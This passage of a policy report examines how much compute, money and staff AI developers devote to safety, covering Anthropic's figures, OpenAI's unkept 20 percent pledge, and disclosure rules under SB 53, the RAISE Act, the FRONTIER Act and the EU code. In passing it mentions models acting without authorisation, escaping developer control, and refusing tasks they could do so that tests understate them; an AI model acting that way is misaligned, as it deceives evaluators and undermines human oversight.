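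Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October. Neither Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the company's costs nor The Indian Express' account of the filing includes a safety total. The company's cost categories would also make a total hard to derive. According to Tom's Hardware, the three main categories are serving paying customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, and all three include compute. R&D combines training, research and any internal use of Claude, so the cost of an interpretability experiment would probably appear in the same line as the cost of training the next model.

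Anthropic's percentage can still give a rough idea of the money involved. Six percent of the $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimated for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 is

0.06 × $5.93 billion ≈ $0.36 billion

A third would be about $1.98 billion, five and a half times as much. Anthropic's total bill of $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure allows the same calculation for the compute minimums that the AI Futures Project suggested.

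| Safety share | Base | Amount for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6% (Anthropic's sample week) | Training, research and internal use | $0.36 billion |
| One-third | Training, research and internal use | $1.98 billion |
| 5% (AI Futures Project, at the start) | All compute and infrastructure | $0.45 billion |
| 25% (AI Futures Project, later) | All compute and infrastructure | $2.24 billion |

On these figures, safety research would receive about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute spending, which would put the company slightly below even the AI Futures Project's starting minimum.

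This is only an illustration, because it combines figures with different bases and periods. The 6 percent comes from a week in July, while the spending covers January to June. The $5.93 billion is an outside estimate of a minimum, and it includes internal uses of Claude that may have nothing to do with AI R&D. The call for one-third referred to R&D budgets, which include salaries as well as compute. Anthropic pays more per unit for compute it buys at short notice, so 6 percent of its chip-hours could be more or less than 6 percent of its costs.

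The gap would remain large even if these estimates were considerably off. If the average safety share for the half-year had been 8 percent, safety compute would have cost about $0.47 billion, and a one-third share would still have cost more than four times as much. How mixed research is classified could make a bigger difference. But Anthropic would have reached a third in the sample week only if research that served safety and capability equally had used about 27 percent of its R&D compute and all of it had counted as safety.

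Including salaries could raise or lower the estimated safety share. A company whose safety researchers run relatively small experiments might devote 6 percent of its compute but 15 percent of its research staff to safety. If compute cost several times as much as staff, as it did at MiniMax and Z.ai, safety's share of combined spending would still be closer to 6 percent.

Some of what developers give up for safety wouldn't appear in any of these shares. Anthropic lost time in a competitive market when it postponed a training run by more than a month, though it could use the chips for something else. It can also lose customers by enforcing its rules. The company estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express. Revenue was $16.29 billion in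 the first half of the year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a figure that thezvi takes from Bloomberg, so these customers brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of their violations were dangerous, and Anthropic kept the money it earned before it cut them off. Still, the revenue at stake could exceed the estimated spending on safety compute, even after adjusting for the longer period.

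### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of safety resources in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and a co-founder, announced a team that they would lead. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the same four years.

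The announcement didn't say how much compute OpenAI had secured, whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received, or how the 20 percent would be spread over the four years. If OpenAI had secured the equivalent of 10,000 chips, for example, the promise could have meant that the team would have 2,000 chips for all four years (8,000 chip-years) or only 500 chips for all four years (2,000 chip-years). OpenAI could also have given the team very little compute until the fourth year.

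Leike and Sutskever both left in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups.

A few days later, *Fortune*'s *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn's sources said the company's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. They interpreted the pledge differently, but said the team had received far less than promised under any of their interpretations.

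The evidence that the team didn't get the promised compute at the promised pace is fairly strong. The unnamed former employees may have a grievance, and they may not have known about all the safety work in the company, but Leike had complained publicly about compute under his own name, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures that would settle the matter. It is harder to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because more than three of the four years remained and the company could have said that most of the compute would come later.

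In July 2024 US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Chief executive Sam Altman replied on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the senators that the commitment had always been meant to cover safety work throughout the company rather than in a single team.

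The 2023 announcement was about aligning superintelligent AI, whereas the "safety efforts" in this restatement could include testing products before release or filtering harmful requests. OpenAI would have had to do much of that work anyway to sell its models. But the base seems to have grown, because Altman spoke of computing resources in general, not just those secured by July 2023.

OpenAI could therefore be devoting more compute to safety than it promised, or much less to the specific problem the promise covered. It hasn't published a total for either, so outsiders can't tell. The original four-year period ends in July 2027.

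### Other developers and outside estimates of compute

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published the share of their resources devoted to safety in 2025 or 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six such reports, according to Soni. These reports can reveal weaknesses in a company's safeguards, but they don't show how much it devotes to safety, because a company with a very small safety team could publish many of them.

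Outsiders know more about how much compute these companies have in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* presents estimates of the computing capacity that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) use for AI. The estimates combine research, training and inference, so they could be used to calculate safety's share of total compute, but not its share of R&D compute. They also don't show how much compute goes to safety.

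Epoch AI's estimate shows how much compute was available in total, but not how much went to safety. Two companies with equal capacity would have the same total even if one gave 1 percent of it to safety and the other gave 20 percent. If Google DeepMind announced how many chips its safety researchers had used in a quarter, readers could use the estimate to calculate roughly what share that was.

Dean and Larsen illustrate their proposed disclosure with an example company that gives 64 percent of its compute to capability R&D and 4 percent to R&D with minimal effects on capabilities. That second share makes up about 6 percent of the company's R&D compute, similar to Anthropic's estimate for July. The example isn't industry data, so the similarity doesn't independently support Anthropic's estimate.

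Grants to outside researchers are easier to see than internal spending, because companies usually announce them. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. Each company's share was tiny compared with what it spent on compute. But such grants are a poor measure of a company's total effort, since nearly all of its safety spending could be internal.

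### Staff counts and safety grades

Counting people avoids some of the difficulties of measuring compute. Outsiders can look at job titles, author lists on papers and the accounts of former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told *Fortune* that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of highly capable future AI, and that about 16 remained by that August (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024).

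This was one former employee's estimate of a particular kind of safety work, and it would have left out most of the people who protected OpenAI's existing products. Reorganisations add to the uncertainty. When OpenAI dissolved Leike and Sutskever's team, some of its members continued similar research elsewhere in the company, so a count based on team names would have exaggerated the decline.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan wrote that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent in 2024 by the time they wrote. This is a more reliable source than an outsider's count, but growth rates don't show what share of the company works on safety. The team would be 90 percent larger whether it started with 10 people or 200, and its share of the company would still fall if the other teams grew faster.

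More recently, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, as CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reported. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi, so these engineers made up nearly 3 percent of its staff. This figure doesn't show how many people already worked on security, how long the 150 will stay there, or how many employees do safety research. A share of all employees is also a poor guide to the share of researchers who work on safety, since many employees may not be researchers.

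Even an exact headcount would miss differences in computing power, so headcounts are most useful alongside a compute figure. If two companies each employed 100 safety researchers but one gave each of them ten times as many chips, the other company's researchers would have to test their ideas on smaller models or wait longer for results, as Leike said his team sometimes did.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts grades companies in areas such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The panel uses public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

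These grades could be related to spending, since a company needs staff to carry out and write up risk assessments. But a company with a small safety budget and good documentation could get a better grade than one that spends heavily and publishes little. The panel also grades practices that cost almost nothing, such as having a clear whistleblowing policy. A grade therefore can't be converted into a percentage of R&D, and the index is more useful for comparing what companies say and do about safety than for estimating their budgets.

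## Do US laws require developers to disclose safety resources?

California and New York both have laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety procedures, but neither requires any developer to disclose how much money, compute or staff time it gives to safety. The main bill in Congress would not change this. However, a company could take on a legal duty about resources by making a promise in its own safety framework, and New York's regulators may have the power to ask for figures.

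### What California requires companies to publish

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

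The main extra duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers can therefore leave biased loan decisions out of the framework, though Bengio and colleagues' call for "safety and ethical use" would cover them. The framework must address ten topics, none of which requires a figure for safety resources.

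| The framework must describe how the developer... | What the answer might reveal about resources |
|---|---|
| Incorporates standards and industry best practices | Nothing, unless a standard itself calls for adequate resources |
| Sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The kinds of tests, but not the compute or staff behind them |
| Applies safeguards based on those assessments | The kinds of safeguards, but not their cost |
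| Reviews risks and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | Perhaps who makes the decision |
| Uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Whether outsiders take part, but not their hours or fees |
| Updates the framework | Nothing |
| Protects unreleased model weights | Security practices, but not the size of the security team |
| Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Perhaps that a response team exists |
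| Uses internal governance to make sure all this happens | Roles and reporting lines, and possibly staffing |
| Manages risks from its own internal use of models | Monitoring methods, but not the compute they use |

The internal governance requirement comes closest to a duty to disclose resources. The company has to explain how it makes sure that employees carry out the other procedures, which take time and equipment. A detailed answer might say that a safety officer reports to the board and leads 60 people who have their own supply of chips. But the company could probably comply by saying only that the officer reports to the board, which wouldn't reveal how many staff or chips the officer has.

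Developers must also publish a transparency report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework.

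A company could describe the extent of outsiders' involvement without quantifying it. For example, it could say that an outside firm had tested the model's knowledge of biology, without mentioning whether the tests lasted two days or two months. Each report also covers only one model. Much safety research, such as general work on interpretability, isn't tied to a particular release and might never appear in a report.

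Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so companies could use them to report resource figures confidentially, but the law doesn't require them to.

One passage in SB 53 resembles a requirement to devote adequate resources to safety. In the findings at the start of the law, the legislature says that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The law's penalties don't apply to these findings, so a company would not break SB 53 just by having a safety team far too small for its models.

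SB 53 deals directly only with the state's own computing resources. It sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, once the legislature provides the money. The plan must cover the cluster's cost and analyse the state's technology workforce. CalCompute might help outside safety researchers, but it wouldn't reveal what frontier developers spend.

### How a promise in a framework could become enforceable

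A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can therefore become legally bound by a commitment in its framework that the law did not otherwise require.

For example, the hypothetical developer from earlier, which spends $2.5 billion a year on R&D compute, might promise in its framework to use at least 20 percent of that compute, or $500 million a year, for work on catastrophic risks. If it provided only $250 million, it would violate SB 53, even though California has no spending minimum.

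Enforceability would depend heavily on the wording. "We will use at least 20 percent" is a commitment, whereas "we expect to invest heavily in safety" gives a court almost nothing to enforce. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent falls somewhere between the two. Even in a framework, it would have been hard to enforce because it was vague about timing and about what the 20 percent was a share of. An enforceable promise would need to specify the total that the percentage applies to, the period it covers and what counts as safety work.

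SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. The rule on statements about managing risk isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it could apply to a blog post or an interview.

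This could make voluntary figures more reliable. If a developer announced that it had used 20 percent of its compute to prevent loss of control, and its own records showed 3 percent, the attorney general would have a strong argument that the statement was materially false. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. An estimate like Anthropic's 6 percent, which relied on best-effort labels, would probably qualify even if better records later produced a different number.

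The exemption doesn't cover breaches of the framework. A company that sincerely but wrongly believed it had provided the promised 20 percent might escape liability for saying so, but it would still have breached its framework.

Outsiders would have trouble discovering either kind of violation, so enforcement would depend heavily on employees. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

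*Fortune*'s sources on OpenAI's pledge spoke to a journalist. Under SB 53, a safety researcher who saw a company break a similar promise in its framework could instead take the evidence to the attorney general, with special whistleblower protection. That protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with safety incidents. An engineer who allocates chips might know the most about the shortfall but fall outside that group, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

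This route has two serious weaknesses. First, a company can change its promise. If it makes a material change to its framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The hypothetical developer could lower its commitment from 20 percent to 5 percent, explain that it needed the chips for other work, and comply with the new version from then on. The public would at least learn about the cut, which it might not if the company had made no written promise.

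The penalty is also small compared with the money at stake. The developer in the example would keep $250 million of compute a year for other uses, and a single violation would cost it at most $1 million, or 0.4 percent of that. A court could impose more for several violations, but SB 53 has no rule that counts each day as a separate violation.

Together these rules give a cautious company a reason to leave numerical promises out of its framework, since such a promise can lead to a lawsuit and the law doesn't require one. Companies may still want to make these promises to attract staff or reassure customers, and both groups have more reason to trust a promise that a state can enforce.

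### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment replaced the original text with text that copies much of SB 53. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, the same ten framework topics and the same contents for transparency reports. Like California's law, it covers the companies that train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it does not cover businesses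 that only use, host or build on other companies' models.

New York requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, whereas California requires only a description of the company's approach. The phrase "in detail" applies to the company's procedures, which it could describe thoroughly without saying what they cost. A regulator could still argue that an account of internal governance lacks detail if it leaves out how many people do the work.

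New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. But it offers employees less help than California does, because the final act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for third-party audits. New York would therefore have fewer ways to find out if a company broke a promise in its framework about resources, although other laws may protect employees who come forward.

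New York also requires large developers to register by filing a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew the statement every two years. It lists the company's names, addresses, contacts and major owners (including anyone with at least 5 percent of a private company), but not its safety resources.

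Large developers must pay for the office's work in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, compute or something else. These fees would fund supervision, not safety research. But if the department charged companies in proportion to their AI spending, it would have to collect spending figures, which could later be used to calculate the share of that spending that goes to safety.

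The office could also ask developers directly about their safety resources. A disclosure statement must contain all the information the office requires, and the office may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act gives examples, such as information about what happened after an incident, but doesn't limit the office to them. A rule requiring every large developer to report its safety spending each year would arguably qualify as such a requirement.

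Developers would have reasonable grounds to challenge such a rule. The examples concern incidents, protocols and frameworks, and a court might decide that the legislature didn't mean to include budgets. Most of the items listed for the disclosure statement also identify the company and its owners. The office's case would be stronger if it tied the figures to the framework, such as by asking how many employees carry out each procedure. The Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience with company accounts than California's emergency services office.

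Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in spring 2026 to increase the transparency and accountability of the largest AI models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The annual audits it requires from 2028 would provide information about safety resources mainly if auditors could ask whether a company had enough staff and compute to carry out its procedures. An auditor who only checked whether the company had followed its framework would have to look at resources only if the framework contained a promise about them. Without such a promise, a company could pass with a very small safety team, provided the team completed every step.

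### AI spending as a threshold in federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create national duties much like those in California and New York, and add regular outside audits. Unlike the state laws, it would use a company's spending on AI to help decide which duties apply.

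An earlier draft from June covered only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold almost nothing would not have been covered. SB 53 has the same gap, since it would require such a company to publish transparency reports but not a safety framework.

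The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures" over the previous 36 months. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures over the same period. One of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin, supports tying the rules to substantial R&D investment because this avoids treating every AI company alike, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

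The expenditures defined in the bill are close to the R&D budget that a one-third rule would need as its base. The definition covers money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company records it as an immediate expense or spreads it over several years. A company therefore couldn't avoid the threshold by changing its accounting.

Under that rule, a large chip purchase would lower a developer's safety share for a year, even if its research and safety spending hadn't changed. If a developer bought $2 billion of chips and used them for four years, ordinary accounts might show an expense of $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act appears to count the whole $2 billion when the company pays or incurs it, so the safety share would fall in the year of the purchase and recover the next. The 36-month window would smooth out some of this change.

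Someone would also have to decide which costs count as development. At its current spending, the hypothetical developer would have an R&D budget of $9 billion over 36 months, making it large but not very large. It also spends $2.5 billion a year on compute for serving customers. If a fifth of that counted as development, perhaps because the company uses customers' conversations to train its next model, the total would rise to $10.5 billion, and the company would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which is a government-licensed private assessor.

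The definition includes some safety work in the total, since it names security and evaluation. Alignment research would probably count as development. It is less clear whether filters that screen customers' requests would count, because they protect a finished product but might be considered security. The FRONTIER Act would help a regulator only with the total. To calculate a safety share, the regulator would still have to settle these questions and identify the safety part of that total.

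It wouldn't even require companies to report the total. A developer well above $10 billion could accept that it was very large without anyone needing to know whether it had spent $11 billion or $60 billion. The registration form would cover much the same information as New York's, with no spending figure. Only companies near a threshold would have much reason to calculate their spending carefully. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds over time, but it would need good information about development costs to do so sensibly.

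In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes a similar test for federal rules. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D. A company with no sales could therefore qualify through its R&D spending. The framework doesn't define R&D.

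Anthropic's proposal to Congress would require these companies to publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and details of each significant new model. None of these would have to include the resources used for safety work. The proposal would also let developers prevent outside evaluators from revealing a model's cost. Anthropic later proposed measuring compute allocation, which suggests that it sees some value in such figures, but its proposal to Congress wouldn't make them compulsory.

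### Whether federal audits could reach resources

The FRONTIER Act's audits might reveal more than its reports. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance with its safety framework. The auditor would also assess the company's internal controls, including how it appointed and "empowered" the senior staff responsible for the framework. An executive with no budget and no authority over compute would have little power, so an auditor could reasonably ask about both. The company would have to give the auditor the records needed for the audit and publish a redacted version of the audit report.

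Very large developers would face a broader review at least every six months, in which the verification organisation would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The standard would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a monitoring team was too small to review dangerous behaviour in time, the organisation could report a deficiency and recommend more staff.

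This would be a kind of adequacy duty, but it would apply to risk reduction in general and cover resources only by implication. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether the response was good enough. This part of the bill would penalise a company for failing to hire the organisation, give it access or answer its reports, but not for refusing to follow its recommendations. However, the Commerce Department could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

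The department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These would have to cover internal governance, among other topics, and the department could try to require companies to name the staff and compute assigned to each procedure. As in New York, a regulator could therefore require companies to disclose safety resources without a new vote by the legislature, but the bill does not oblige it to.

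| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test for publishing a framework | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| Must state safety resources | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty for breaking own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |

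The daily penalty could make breaking a promise about resources more expensive than keeping it. If the hypothetical developer fell $250 million short of its own commitment for a full year, and a court treated this as one continuing violation, the penalty could reach $365 million.

The FRONTIER Act's rule against false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate and makes in a model's transparency report, on subjects the report must address. A false claim about safety spending in a blog post would not violate it.

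### The dispute over replacing state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also override, or "preempt", much of the state law described above. States could not set their own rules for frontier developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as targets.

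Preemption would probably prevent New York from using its rulemaking power to require resource figures, since that would be an additional transparency obligation. It could also override California's broader ban on false statements. It is less clear whether preemption would block a state spending minimum, which isn't a rule about transparency, audits or incident reports. But a state would need reports or audits to check whether companies were meeting the minimum, and the federal law could stop the state from requiring them.

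The bill is still far from becoming law. House leadership referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could become part of a larger package eligible for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate Commerce Committee also planned to take up frontier AI legislation, according to *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

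President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and in June 2026 Broadband Breakfast described the effort as stalled in the courts. The threat of losing funding might persuade a state to weaken its law, but the order doesn't repeal any state law.

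Anthropic opposes federal preemption of state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and it would limit preemption to the subjects that the federal law covers. Anthropic's proposal does not require developers to disclose safety resources, so a federal law could meet this condition without requiring that disclosure.

### Why lawmakers might leave resources out

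The omission arose partly because legislators based these laws on what developers already did or had promised to do. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, the office of Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, described the bill as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law. Developers had already promised to test their models and publish safety procedures, but they rarely published what they spent on safety, so the legislature had no common practice to adopt. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law while the most demanding ones failed. A bill that also covered safety budgets might have met more resistance.

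Companies have a stronger reason than habit to keep their safety resources secret. A detailed breakdown of compute could show competitors that a company was preparing a large training run or had given up on a line of research. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe what they removed and why.

This is a good argument against publishing the compute used for each project, but a weaker one against publishing an annual total. Anthropic released its safety share for one week in July without revealing the individual projects. A state could also collect the figures confidentially, as California already does with assessments of internal risks. But if lawmakers added a resource figure to the list of public disclosures, companies might redact it as a trade secret, so the law would need to specify whether they could.

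Reporting would also take work. Anthropic's difficulty in dividing its compute by purpose shows that even a well-funded company may not have the records. A new company with 50 employees would struggle more, and California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Lawmakers could limit the duty to large developers, which could easily afford a few accountants, but agreeing on what to count would be harder.

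The most important objection is that the public cares about results, and resources are only inputs. A small, talented team could achieve more than a much better-funded rival. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for having independent organisations judge whether a company's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. By this reasoning, an assessor should check whether a monitoring system catches dangerous behaviour, regardless of what the company paid for it.

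It would be better to measure safety results directly if assessors could do so reliably. But catastrophes are rare, and a careless company can go years without one by luck. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't measure results either. They mostly require companies to describe and follow procedures, and figures for safety staff and compute would help readers judge those descriptions. For example, if a company's framework promised thorough testing before every release, but its reports showed that it had doubled the number of models it released and halved its testing staff, an auditor would know to check its testing first.

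## Does the EU require developers to disclose safety resources?

The EU requires some disclosure of safety resources, but no EU rule makes a developer state its total safety spending or spend a minimum amount. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to give "appropriate" resources to the people who manage the most serious risks from their models. They must also describe to a regulator the resources they give the teams that test those models.

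### The AI Act and the code of practice

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, binds any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Some duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that the most advanced capabilities will cause widespread harm, for example to public health or safety. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

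Article 55 of the act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. These duties take staff and compute, but the article does not mention either.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed independent experts to write a code explaining how a company could fulfil these duties. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had co-written the call for a third of R&D budgets. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) appeared on 10 July. Signing is voluntary. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with Article 55, though following the code isn't conclusive proof. The experts who drafted its safety and security chapter assumed that the duties on systemic risk would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

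### The duty to provide appropriate resources

Signatories to the code promise in Commitment 8 to define who is responsible for systemic risk, to give those people appropriate resources, and to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The responsibilities extend from the board to operational teams. For example, a large company could assign oversight to a board committee and the management of risks to its head of research. A chief risk officer with no role in research or product development could monitor how well the risks were managed.

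Measure 8.2 sets out the promise about resources in more detail. The company's management body must oversee the allocation, which has to be appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models. "Management body" covers both the executives who run the company and the directors who supervise them. The allocation must include:

- human resources
- financial resources
- access to information and knowledge
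- computational resources

The code's glossary treats such a list as a minimum, so a company needs to provide all four. A signatory that paid its safety staff well but gave them hardly any chips, roughly Leike's complaint about OpenAI, would struggle to show that it had complied.

Measure 8.2 sets no amount, percentage or formula for safety resources. It requires them to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so companies must provide adequate resources. They can use the word "necessary" to argue that they don't have to pay for more than the risk requires.

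The duty may not cover everything a developer would call safety work. It concerns people assigned responsibility for systemic risks from the company's own models. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The duty clearly covers a team that tests a new model for these risks. It might not cover a team studying how to align systems far more capable than any the company has built, although the scientists who asked for a third of R&D budgets wanted this kind of research.

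### Resources for testing and for incidents

The code is more specific about model evaluations, the tests of what a model can do and tends to do. An appendix requires evaluation teams to have adequate staff, compute and time, as well as engineering support. They must have enough compute to run long tests, run several tests at once and repeat them. The engineers should look for software bugs and cases where the model refused a task it could have done, since both make a model look less capable than it is.

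The resources available to evaluators can change the result of a test. Suppose they want to know whether a model can break into a company's network. If they have only enough compute to run it for an hour, it might fail, while a criminal who let it run for two days might succeed. Their lack of compute would then lead them to report that the model was safe.

The closest thing to a numerical minimum in the final code is in the appendix, which gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and evaluation methods. A company could justify a shorter period for a simple test. It could also satisfy the example with a team of two, because the appendix gives no figure for staff or compute.

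Signatories must normally also use independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. A signatory may skip this step if its model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

In Commitment 9, signatories separately promise to provide resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents, matched to the severity of the incident and how far their model was involved. The reporting deadlines are a better guide to what a company needs than the word "appropriate". A company has two days to send a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. A developer with nobody on call at weekends could easily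 miss the two-day deadline, and a regulator could prove the delay without judging the developer's budget.

### What the AI Office and the public receive

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, receives far more than the public does.

| Document | Who sees it | What it must contain about safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of its approval | Who is responsible for managing risks, but no amounts |
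| Model report | The AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market | The access and other resources given to evaluators |
| Incident reports | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Nothing |
| Public summaries of the framework and model reports | Anyone, but only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Nothing |
| Records of key decisions on managing risk | The AI Office, on request | Possibly budget decisions |

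Only the model report must describe safety resources. For example, a company might write that 12 employees tested the model for 25 business days and used 200,000 chip-hours, and that an outside firm had access for three weeks. The company can leave out the part about outside evaluators if it arranges for them to send the same information directly to the AI Office. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require companies to report anything like this.

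The requirement has two limits. Developers must give a description but not figures, so a company could try describing its compute only as "substantial", and the AI Office would have to ask for more. The requirement also covers only evaluation. Developers must explain in the report what safeguards protect the model, but not how many people run them or what they cost, and they needn't mention their interpretability or alignment research. The AI Office could therefore read every model report from a developer and still be unable to calculate the developer's safety share.

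The records of key decisions could partly fill this gap. If a board halved the budget of the team that monitors AI agents, that would arguably be a key decision about reducing risk, and the company would have to keep track of it. But signatories don't have to gather these records in one place until the AI Office requests them, so the Office would need to know what to ask for.

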